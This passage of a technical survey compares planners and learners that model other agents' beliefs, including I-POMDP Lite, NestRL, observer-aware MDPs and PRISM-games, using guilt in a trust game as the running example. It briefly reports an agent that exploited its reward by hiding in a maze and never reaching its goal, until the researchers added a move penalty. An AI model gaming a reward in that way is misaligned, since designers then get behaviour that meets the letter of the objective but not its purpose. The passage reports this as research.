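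Hoang and Low compared the two planners in the game with ten physical states. One opponent was an ordinary POMDP agent and the other saw the state perfectly. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 contests of 40 stages each.

| Planner | Moves planned ahead | Reward against POMDP opponent | Reward against fully observing opponent | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 seconds |
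| I-POMDP | 3 | Out of memory | Out of memory | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 17.40 | 24.23 | 0.45 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 seconds |

I-POMDP Lite did better even against the POMDP opponent, whose beliefs the full I-POMDP could represent correctly. Hoang and Low suggest that planning further ahead more than made up for the simpler model of j. The agents' observations were also fairly accurate, so the POMDP opponent often behaved as if it could see the state. In a game with 100 states and 20 observations, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 moves ahead in about six and a half hours, while the full I-POMDP couldn't plan two moves ahead in 12 hours.

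Hoang and Low proved that the loss from using I-POMDP Lite is at most proportional to the largest error in its predictions of j's actions. This guarantee assumes that i's reward doesn't depend on j's beliefs, so it doesn't cover rewards that include guilt.

In the trust game, a level-0 truster in I-POMDP Lite assumes the trustee chooses at random, so her α is always 0.5. A trustee with θ = 1.5 would value Keep at 2.5 and never share. At higher levels, her α may depend on the physical state and her level, but not on her own experience. A designer could use I-POMDP Lite to predict what the truster will do and add a separate variable for what she expects. If she judges the trustee by how often he has shared with others, this variable might need only a few values.

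Finite-state controllers, whose internal states ("nodes") each prescribe an action, can also leave out j's beliefs. Bounded policy iteration, a method for solving POMDPs, repeatedly improves a controller while limiting its number of nodes. If i uses a controller only for its own plan, guilt causes no new difficulty, because the program can still evaluate each node against each model of j. But if i also models j as a controller, it loses the information about j's expectations. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018) point out in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* that a finite-state controller doesn't represent the other agent's beliefs or preferences.

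A designer could attach an expected payoff to each of j's nodes, but in the trust game the node for In covers every α from 0.5 to 1. If the solver treated all these trusters as having an α of 0.75, its estimate of the guilt of a trustee with θ = 1.5 could be off by as much as 0.75. Splitting the node into five, each covering a 0.1 range of α, would reduce the largest error to 0.15.

### Learning j's beliefs from its actions

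The particle filter experiments assumed that i already knew j's frame. Han and Gmytrasiewicz extended the method so that i could also learn how j thinks the world works, how accurately j observes and what j wants. In their tiger game, a model of j has eight unknown numbers: j's initial belief, two numbers each for its transition and observation functions, and three rewards. Agent i starts with 2,000 random combinations of these numbers. It gives more weight to combinations that fit its observations, then varies them slightly to consider new ones.

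In the hardest of the three tests, j opened a door only after hearing three growls in a row from the other side. After 50 steps, i's average estimates were close to the true values. For example, i estimated that j heard growls correctly 82% of the time (the true figure was 85%) and that j's reward for meeting the tiger was −99.23 (the true reward was −100). Agent i also predicted j's actions more accurately than an agent that assumed j acted at random or one that assumed j drew actions from a fixed distribution.

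In the other two tests, j's actions were easier to predict but gave less information about its model. In one, j always listened because listening earned the same reward as finding the prize. Han and Gmytrasiewicz note that when j's behaviour is simple, many models can produce it. The method in the conference version, accepted at NIPS 2018, also learned j's level. One NIPS reviewer found the results rather inconclusive and pointed out the lack of standard baselines.

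For guilt, the ambiguity matters even if i's predictions are perfect. Suppose a trustee starts out thinking every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a truster with a fixed α always goes in. Her first choice raises his average estimate of α to 0.75, and he learns nothing more from later rounds. With θ = 1.5, he values Keep at 1.75, so he shares every time. He does this even if her α is really 0.6, in which case he would keep the money if he knew it.

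A truster who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, because she is more likely to go in when she expects more. If she follows the exp(λU) rule with λ = 1, she goes in 55% of the time when α is 0.6 and 65% of the time when it is 0.8. But if her α is 0.8, a trustee who first thought the two values equally likely would still need about 160 rounds, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 0.8. He could learn much faster by asking her what she expects, if he had reason to think she would answer honestly.

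### Replacing beliefs with a learned summary

Some recent solvers use neural networks to avoid calculating beliefs explicitly. *IPOMDP-Net* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) took an early step by building an I-POMDP planner into a neural network. After training, the network could plan in environments it had not seen, including larger ones. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) went further and replaced the belief update itself with a summary that a network learns from experience.

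The agents were trained and tested in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks each have to choose one of three recipes without talking to each other. Each recipe needs an ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and the cooks can't cross over, so they succeed only if they choose the same recipe.

The training follows the levels of an I-POMDP. The level-0 cooks are simple programs that each make one recipe and ignore their partner. Biswas and colleagues trained level-1 cooks with these partners, then trained a level-2 cook with ten of the level-1 cooks. They kept the lower-level cooks fixed while their partner trained, to prevent two cooks from developing signals that nobody else would understand. They proved that such signals can't arise if the level-0 cooks have none and a single strategy can work well with every training partner.

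At each step, one part of the level-2 cook's network condenses all the cook's observations and actions from up to five games with the same partner into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Another part chooses an action based on the embedding and the current observation. Training adjusts both parts to increase the reward from cooking, so the embedding tends to include information about the partner that helps the cook earn more reward, but it need not include what the partner believes.

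Biswas and colleagues paired the level-2 cook with level-1 cooks it had never encountered, and the teams completed a recipe in 82% of games. The same network trained only with level-0 partners succeeded in 63%. Five other network designs also did better after nested training, and the best of them reached 92%. The improvement seems to come mainly from training with partners that adapt, rather than from a particular kind of embedding.

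A harder version had six recipes, and each partner could make only two of them. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, which had trained only with level-0 partners. An agent based on the language model GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of games in the easier version but only 33% in the harder one. In a study where 25 people played the easier version, NestRL and its human partner completed the recipe in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for an earlier method.

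The level-1 cooks usually waited to see which recipe their partner would choose. The level-2 cook learned to choose first, and did so in 79.6% of its games with unfamiliar level-1 cooks. In the harder version, it often picked up an ingredient and watched how its partner reacted before putting anything on the plate. If the partner couldn't use its first choice, it switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time, but the pair completed a recipe in only 21% of those games.

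These results show that an embedding can support good predictions and useful probing, but not that it contains the partner's beliefs. In the trust game, a network trained only on money would not be rewarded for distinguishing a truster with an α of 0.6 from one with an α of 0.8, so it could treat them alike, as a solver that merges equivalent models does.

A designer could make the difference matter by including guilt in the reward during training. The training program can access the frozen partner's network, though the trustee can't. NestRL also trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come, so the partner's critic gives a rough estimate of what the partner expects. If the program uses this estimate to calculate guilt, training should lead the trustee's embedding to keep any evidence about the partner's expectations that would improve the trustee's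 choices.

The critic's estimate would need some adjustment because, in Overcooked, it includes small rewards for handling objects and making progress, as well as 10 points for a finished dish. Training another network to predict only the partner's material payoff might work better. Guilt would also have little effect in this game because the cooks share all their rewards, so neither can gain by disappointing the other. Biswas and colleagues leave situations with partly conflicting interests to future work.

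The designer could also train the embedding to predict the partner's expected payoff directly. Some of the other designs do something similar. The one that reached 92% learns to predict the partner's observations and actions, and a partner's observations are good evidence of its beliefs. With either approach, the trustee would base its estimate of what trusters expect on the ones it meets in training. If those who go in have α values of 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, a trustee with θ = 1.5 learns to share. If it then plays with trusters who go in with an α of about 0.6, it will share more often than its guilt justifies.

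### How the solvers compare

None of the tests described above used a reward that depends on j's beliefs. In the table, "reported" marks information from an algorithm's published descriptions, and "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from how the algorithm works. Everything in the last column is inferred. In longer interactions, every method would also need a record of what j expected at the moment that matters for guilt.

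| Method | What it keeps of j's beliefs | Can a program calculate guilt from it? | What a designer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive particle filter | A random sample of j's possible beliefs (reported) | Yes (inferred) | Guilt in the reward for each particle, and perhaps more particles |
| Interactive point-based value iteration | Every belief j could reach from a few starting models (reported) | Yes (inferred) | Guilt in the value stored for each model |
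| Nested Monte Carlo tree search | The history j has seen, which determines its belief (reported) | Yes, with sampling error (inferred) | An estimate of j's expected payoff in each simulation |
| Bayesian learning of j's model | A sample of j's possible beliefs and frames (reported) | Yes, but j's actions may reveal little about its expectations (inferred) | Other evidence of what j expects |
| Merging by behavioural equivalence | Only the differences that affect j's behaviour (reported) | Only in special cases (inferred) | Average guilt for each class and physical state, or smaller classes |
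| Clustering of similar models | K representative beliefs (reported) | Approximately (inferred) | A limit on how much expectations differ within a group |
| Finite-state controllers as models of j | None (reported) | No (inferred) | An expected payoff for each node, and perhaps more nodes |
| I-POMDP Lite | None (reported) | Only a guilt that ignores j's own experience (inferred) | A separate variable for what j expects |
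| NestRL | A learned summary with no explicit beliefs (reported) | Not reliably (inferred) | Guilt in the training reward, or training to predict j's expected payoff |

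## Simpler models whose rewards still use others' beliefs

When a full I-POMDP takes too much computation to solve, a designer can simplify the model instead of the solver. In three simpler kinds of model, the reward still depends on another agent's belief. Observer-aware MDPs (OAMDPs) assume that agent i always knows what agent j believes. Guilt-averse reinforcement learners keep a rough estimate of what j expects, and learn by trial and error instead of planning. An extension of the program PRISM-games searches for psychological equilibria, in which all players' beliefs are correct.

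### Observer-aware MDPs

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian is about to step out. The car would save time by braking late, but the pedestrian might then fear that it hasn't noticed anyone. Miura and Zilberstein designed the OAMDP for agents that need to take such impressions into account. Like an ordinary MDP, it has states S, actions A, a transition function T, a discount factor γ and a starting state, and the agent can see the current state. It also has three new parts:

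- Θ is a finite set of characteristics that the agent might have, such as goals, intentions or abilities.
- B(h) is the belief about Θ that the agent assumes the observer holds after a history h of states and actions.
- R(s, a, b) is the reward for action a in state s when the observer's belief is b.

In the crosswalk example, Θ contains "aware of the pedestrian" and "not aware". The more certain the pedestrian is that the car is aware, the higher the reward.

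B can be any function, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a Bayesian observer who thinks the agent follows the exp(λU) rule. In one of their mazes, an agent with λ = 1 has about an 8% chance of taking its first step south if heading for one goal and about 5% if heading for the other. An observer who starts at 50:50 and sees this step therefore gives the first goal a probability of about 0.62. An agent that wants the observer to recognise that goal makes a detour to the south.

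Other rewards can encourage an agent to make the observer believe in a false goal, or penalise it when its actions look random. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that making a plan easier to read usually makes it less efficient, so designers have to balance legibility against efficiency.

The observer in these examples doesn't suspect that the agent is trying to influence anyone. Miura and Zilberstein note that a suspicious observer who saw the agent move towards one goal might conclude that it was really heading for the other. An OAMDP can include such an observer, but the designer has to build the suspicion into B.

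### From an I-POMDP to an OAMDP

Miura and Zilberstein proved that an I-POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions. The table applies these assumptions to the trust game, with the trustee as agent i and the truster as the observer.

| Assumption | Consequence in the trust game |
|---|---|
| The observer has no choices to make | The model has to begin after the truster has chosen In |
| Agent i knows the observer's frame | The trustee knows how the truster forms her expectations |
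| The observer sees every state and every action by i | The trustee can't hide anything he does |
| Agent i sees every state | The trustee has no physical facts to discover |
| The reward depends only on the state, i's action and the observer's belief | Simple guilt is allowed if α can be calculated from that belief |

The proof is by induction over time steps. At the start, agent i knows the model of the observer, j. At each step, i sees everything j sees and knows how j will interpret it, so i also knows j's next model. Agent i therefore always gives probability 1 to a single interactive state and doesn't need a belief about j.

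The pedestrian breaks the first assumption by walking across the road. Miura and Zilberstein consider the assumption reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the other way round.

### Why the value function has no vectors

A POMDP planner can store the value of a plan as a vector because the agent's belief only supplies the weights for an average. In an OAMDP, the reward depends on the observer's belief and can be any function of it, such as a distance, so a plan's value need not be linear in that belief. In an I-POMDP, value is still linear in i's own belief, but an OAMDP agent is always certain of the interactive state, so this linearity doesn't help the planner.

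The value function can even jump between nearly identical observer beliefs, as Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) note in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*. Suppose an observer thinks a trustee almost certainly never shares, but has a one-in-a-million chance of being an altruist who always does. If he shares once, the observer becomes certain that he is an altruist. An observer who had ruled out altruists could not conclude this. The trustee can therefore give the two observers very different beliefs whenever he likes, though they started with almost the same ones. This doesn't happen in a POMDP, where the belief is the agent's own. The agent would give the surprising event a one-in-a-million chance, so it would hardly affect the plan's value.

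### Replacing beliefs with histories

Once the designer has fixed B, the same history always produces the same belief. The reward can therefore be written as a function of the history alone:

R′(h, a) = R(s, a, B(h))

where s is the last state in h. Miura and Zilberstein point out that this makes the OAMDP a special case of a decision process with non-Markovian rewards, meaning rewards that depend on the past as well as on the current state.

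For example, suppose the earlier truster, who thinks the trustee is either a machine that shares 90% of the time or one that shares 10% of the time, has to go in every round. After the first round, her α is 0.82 if he shared and 0.18 if he kept the money. With θ = 1.5, keeping the money in the second round is worth 1.54 to him if he shared in the first and 3.46 if he didn't. A designer could put these two numbers in a table that lists rewards by history and get the same behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

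The table would be correct only for a truster who starts with this belief and updates it in this way. If two trusters could see the same history and expect different things, the trustee would need an I-POMDP to work out which of them he was facing.

Tracking beliefs instead of histories also makes the problem smaller. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible histories, but α depends only on how many times he shared, so the truster can have only 11 beliefs. If the observer is Bayesian, a planner can treat each combination of physical state and observer belief as one state of an ordinary MDP.

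### Why OAMDPs are still hard to solve

Miura and Zilberstein proved that solving OAMDPs with a Bayesian observer and a finite number of moves is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can explore the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time, without storing the whole tree.

To show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, they turned a known hard problem into an OAMDP. That problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when each of its variables comes with "for every" or "there exists". In the OAMDP, the values of the "for every" variables are set at random and the agent picks the others. The state records only the latest value, but the observer's belief records all of them, because Θ contains one characteristic for each variable and the observer's probability for that characteristic drops to zero if the variable is false. The agent gets a reward of 1 at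 the end if the values make the formula true.

In the statement "for every x there exists a y that differs from x", x and y can each be true or false. x is set at random, then the agent gives y the opposite value and always gets a reward of 1. If the statement is instead "there exists a y that differs from every x", the agent must choose y before x is set, so it gets 1 only half the time. In general, the agent can guarantee a reward of 1 only if the statement is true, so a program that could solve every OAMDP could also decide every such statement. The problem is hard because the observer's belief serves as a memory. An ordinary MDP with the same states would be easy to solve.

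### Solving OAMDPs in practice

Miura and Zilberstein tested two search methods on mazes, block-stacking problems and the crosswalk, with limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The exact method, AO*, ran out of time or memory on one maze problem and one version of the crosswalk. UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that ran up to 100,000 simulations, made the agent's behaviour easier to interpret in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. In the crosswalk problem, the most legible plan was to brake immediately and keep braking until the car stopped. They left tests with human observers to future work.

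Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, introduced two methods that divide the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid. Grid-VI updates the value at every grid point, while Grid-RTDP focuses on the states that look most promising. Both have theoretical guarantees, and Grid-RTDP, when stopped early, did about as well as an existing method without them. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of characteristics. If probabilities are multiples of 0.1, it has 66 points for three characteristics and 92,378 for ten.

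Lepers and colleagues extended the OAMDP to observers who can't see everything. The agent sees the full state and knows what the observer has seen, so it can still calculate the observer's belief. The observer can now be unsure about something that changes over time, such as the agent's next action. This version is also PSPACE-complete.

In the experiments, an agent crossed a maze in which the observer could see only some of the cells. The solver, a version of the POMDP method HSVI, kept upper and lower bounds on the value of each pair of a state and a belief. Because the value function had jumps, the solver could not use the value at one belief to bound the value at nearby beliefs. The table shows average total rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better.

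| What the agent's reward encourages | Observer-aware agent | Agent taking the best ordinary route | Agent behaving as the observer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing its goal (the left one) | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Not looking random | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Making its next action predictable | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Making its next position predictable | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

To reveal its goal, the agent returned several times to the visible cell nearest that goal before going on. In a smaller maze, it avoided a visible cell that lay on the way to another goal, because the observer would take the agent's absence from that cell as evidence against the other goal.

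Rewarding the agent only for making its next action predictable had an unintended result. The agent could stay in a hidden part of the maze and choose "down" forever. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else but predicted "down" correctly every time, so the agent lost no reward by never reaching its goal. Lepers and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty for each move.

### Guilt as part of a learner's reward

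Reward shaping adds terms to a learning agent's reward. Designers often use it to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but Nguyen and colleagues used it to make cooperation the best choice for guilt-averse agents in stag hunts.

Each agent keeps two estimates. One, p, is the probability that its partner will cooperate. The other, q, is the probability that it thinks its partner gives to its own cooperation. Agent i's estimate of j's expected payoff is

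φⱼ = Σ p(cⱼ) q(cᵢ) πⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the two agents' choices, πⱼ is j's material payoff, and the sum covers all four combinations of choices. After each game, i's reward takes the usual form for simple guilt:

πᵢ − θ max{0, φⱼ − πⱼ}

In the version of the stag hunt with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0, suppose i thinks there is an 80% chance that j will hunt the stag, and that j is 90% sure i will do so. Then φⱼ is 28.8 + 0 + 5.4 + 0.4 = 34.6. This is slightly too low if j planned to hunt the stag, because j then expected 0.9 × 40 = 36. The formula averages over j's possible plans, although j knows which plan it has chosen.

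As well as a φⱼ above 20, ruling out the equilibrium in which both hunt hares requires

θ > 20 / (min{φⱼ, 30} − 20)

The sensitivity θ must therefore be above 2 if j expects at least 30, above 4 if j expects 25, and above 20 if j expects 21. Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in this game, so any expectation above 20.1 was enough. After 500 steps, agents that updated q were more likely to cooperate than guilt-averse agents that didn't, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

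Nguyen and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which two agents could attack a beast for a reward of 300 or collect treasures worth 10 each. Adding guilt to an existing learning method led the agents to attack the beast together sooner. In all these experiments, a program told the agents after each game whether each had cooperated. Outside a simple game, an agent might have to work this out for itself.

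Agent i also doesn't know whether j feels guilt, so it predicts that j will maximise its own material payoff. It therefore expects j to hunt the stag only if j is more than two-thirds sure that i will too. But suppose j has a θ of 200 and thinks i expects 25. Then j will hunt the stag even if it is certain that i won't, because hunting a hare would leave i with at most 20. Agent i can therefore mispredict an agent just like itself. It can partly correct for this by relying less on such predictions each time one fails.

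A more recent learner takes the strength of guilt from human data but leaves out the partner's belief. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. They compared how much a partner's bad result reduced people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves and when the partner had made it. The difference, 1.118, became the guilt weight w. A learner that chose the lottery for both players then lost

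w max{0, average lottery payoff − partner's payoff}

The table compares how often people and learners chose the safe payment.

| | Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 0 | 10.1% |
| Weak guilt | 0.5 | 15.0% |
| Standard guilt | 1 | 39.8% |
| Guilt fitted to human data | 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People | – | 48.4% |

The fitted weight gave the closest match, but this is weak evidence that it measures human guilt. The weight's standard error was 7.39, so the data fit a wide range of weights, including zero. The weight is also expressed in points on a happiness scale, whereas the learner's reward applies it to money. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference between the results for weights of 1 and 1.118 may be due to chance.

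This penalty also doesn't depend on beliefs. The formula uses the lottery's average payoff instead of what the partner expected, so the guilt is the same whether the partner was sure of getting the safe payment or expected a gamble. An ordinary reward function can represent the penalty.

### Psychological equilibria in PRISM-games

Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended PRISM-games, a program for analysing games that involve chance, to psychological games. In a psychological equilibrium, beliefs match what the players do, so the program can replace every belief in a utility function with the probability of the action that the belief is about. For example, if a trustee's utility depends on α, the program replaces α with the probability that he shares.

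For a game with a single round, the program considers every support, which is a list of the actions that each player uses with positive probability. For each support, it looks for probabilities that make all the actions a player uses equally good for that player, with no unused action better. If several equilibria exist, the program chooses the one with the highest total utility. The number of supports grows from 9 for two players with two actions each to 29,791 for three players with five actions each.

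Psychological games are harder than ordinary games even when only one player has a choice. In one of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' examples, player 2 chooses between two actions and always gets 0. Player 1 has no choice and gets an expected utility of

(40/9)p − (400/81)p²

where p is the probability of player 2's first action. Any p is an equilibrium because player 2 doesn't care. In an ordinary game, the total would be a straight line in p, so the program would need to check only p = 0 and p = 1. Here these give totals of 0 and about −0.49, but p = 0.45 gives 1. The program therefore has to solve a non-linear optimisation problem for each support.

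For games with several rounds, the program works backwards from the end and solves a one-round game in each state. This requires beliefs to be local, meaning that the reward in a state can depend only on what players expect to happen in that state. If the reward depended on what they had expected in an earlier state, the program couldn't calculate it, because that state wouldn't have been solved yet.

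One case study concerns a driver and a pedestrian who wants to cross illegally. The driver can slow down or maintain speed, and the pedestrian can cross or wait. Each player's utility depends on how likely the other's action was. A pedestrian who crosses also loses μ times the probability of crossing. This loss represents the fear of being caught.

For any μ, there is an equilibrium in which the driver maintains speed and the pedestrian waits. When μ is 2, there is also an equilibrium in which the driver slows down with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2, so one time in eight the pedestrian steps in front of a car that isn't slowing down. Given the utilities, the driver slows down with probability 1/2 + μ/8 in this kind of equilibrium. A greater fear of being caught makes the driver more likely to slow down, but the pedestrian still crosses half the time. This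 equilibrium disappears when μ rises above 4, and at μ = 5 the pedestrian always waits.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also extended the crossing game to several rounds. They added two counters to the state for how often the driver had slowed down and the pedestrian had waited, and a number for how reliably the players noticed these actions. When the players paid more attention, the pedestrian crossed less often on average. With imperfect attention, the five-round game had 91 states and took about 6 seconds to solve, while the ten-round game had 506 states and took about 59 seconds. There were too many equilibria to calculate them all, so the program picked one at random in each state, and these results are averages over ten runs.

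*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to games in which the probabilities of events are uncertain. The method looks for ordinary Nash equilibria, so it doesn't cover belief-dependent rewards.

### Which motives each model can express

Nguyen and colleagues tested simple guilt, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested reciprocity in one-round games. The other entries in the table are inferences from how each model works.

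| Model | Simple guilt | Guilt from blame | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAMDP | Yes, if i knows exactly what j expects | Yes, if the designer lists the intentions that j might suspect | No |
| Guilt-averse learner | Yes, using a rough estimate of what j expects | No | Only with a different reward |
| PRISM-games | Yes, if j's expectations are correct | In simple one-round games | In one-round games and some longer ones |

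An OAMDP can represent the daughter's guilt about not phoning her father if she knows exactly how likely he thought a call was, but it can't represent her being unsure whether he was waiting. In an OAMDP of the trust game, a trustee who knows that α is 0.8 can calculate his guilt, but he can't learn α from the truster's decision to go in.

Nguyen and colleagues' learner can be unsure about α, but it wouldn't learn α from this decision either, because it moves its estimate towards its own past behaviour. In the earlier example with four types of truster, the trustee shared because it saw In, but a learner with the same guilt sensitivity and starting estimate would keep the money.

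Other evidence might show what a truster expects. *Games with Noisy Signals About Emotions* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2025) develops a theory of games in which players see imperfect signs of each other's emotions and can use them to infer each other's beliefs. None of the three simpler models includes this kind of inference.

PRISM-games can represent the trustee's guilt because α is a belief about what he will do in the current state. With θ = 1.5, two of the trust game's three equilibria have the same total utility after In. In one, he shares and each player gets 2. In the other, he keeps the money, as the truster expected, and he gets 4 and she gets 0. The program breaks ties in favour of the player with the lowest number, so the order in which the designer lists the players determines whether they cooperate. If the truster is player 1, he shares and she goes in. If the trustee is player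 1, he keeps the money, so she stays out and they get 1 each.

An OAMDP can represent guilt from blame because it already tracks what the observer believes about the agent. The designer can let each characteristic in Θ stand for a different intention and record how much an agent with that intention expected to let the observer down. Blame is then the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability the observer assigns to each intention.

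But this reward can encourage the agent to avoid information. Suppose that after going in, the truster sends the trustee a message saying she expects 1.6, and she can see whether he opens it. If he opens it and keeps the money, she blames him for the full 1.6. If he doesn't open it, she assumes he thought she expected nothing and doesn't blame him. With θ = 1.5, keeping the money is worth 1.6 to him in the first case and 4 in the second, so he leaves the message unopened and keeps the money. If he knew her α was 0.8 and felt simple guilt, keeping the money would be worth 1.6 either way, and he would share.

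PRISM-games can represent guilt from blame in a one-round version of the trust game, where keeping the money after In is worth 4 − 2θαq and q is the probability of In. It can't do so in the two-move version, because q then concerns an earlier state and the belief isn't local. It also can't work out whom a player would suspect after an unexpected event, as when Cleo finds that her money is gone. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's dynamic theory allows players to update their beliefs in this way, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave such updating to future work. The guilt-averse learner doesn't estimate what j thinks i expected, so it can't calculate blame.

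An OAMDP can't represent reciprocity towards the observer, because the observer never acts and so can't be kind or unkind. A learner could calculate kindness from the estimates it already has. In the stag hunt, if j is 90% sure that i will hunt the stag, j expects to give i a payoff of 39 by hunting it too and 2 by hunting a hare, so hunting the stag has a kindness of 18.5. But the designer would have to replace the guilt penalty with a reward for returning kindness.

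Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed reciprocity in games where one player makes a fair or greedy proposal and the other responds. They treated the two moves as simultaneous to keep beliefs local. The trust game doesn't need this change, because the kindness of In depends only on α, which is about the trustee's choice in the current state. This is true only because Out ends the game. If the trustee also had a choice after Out, the kindness of In would depend on the truster's belief about that choice, which belongs to a different state. With Y = 1.2, the program should find the equilibrium in which the trustee shares two-thirds of the time.
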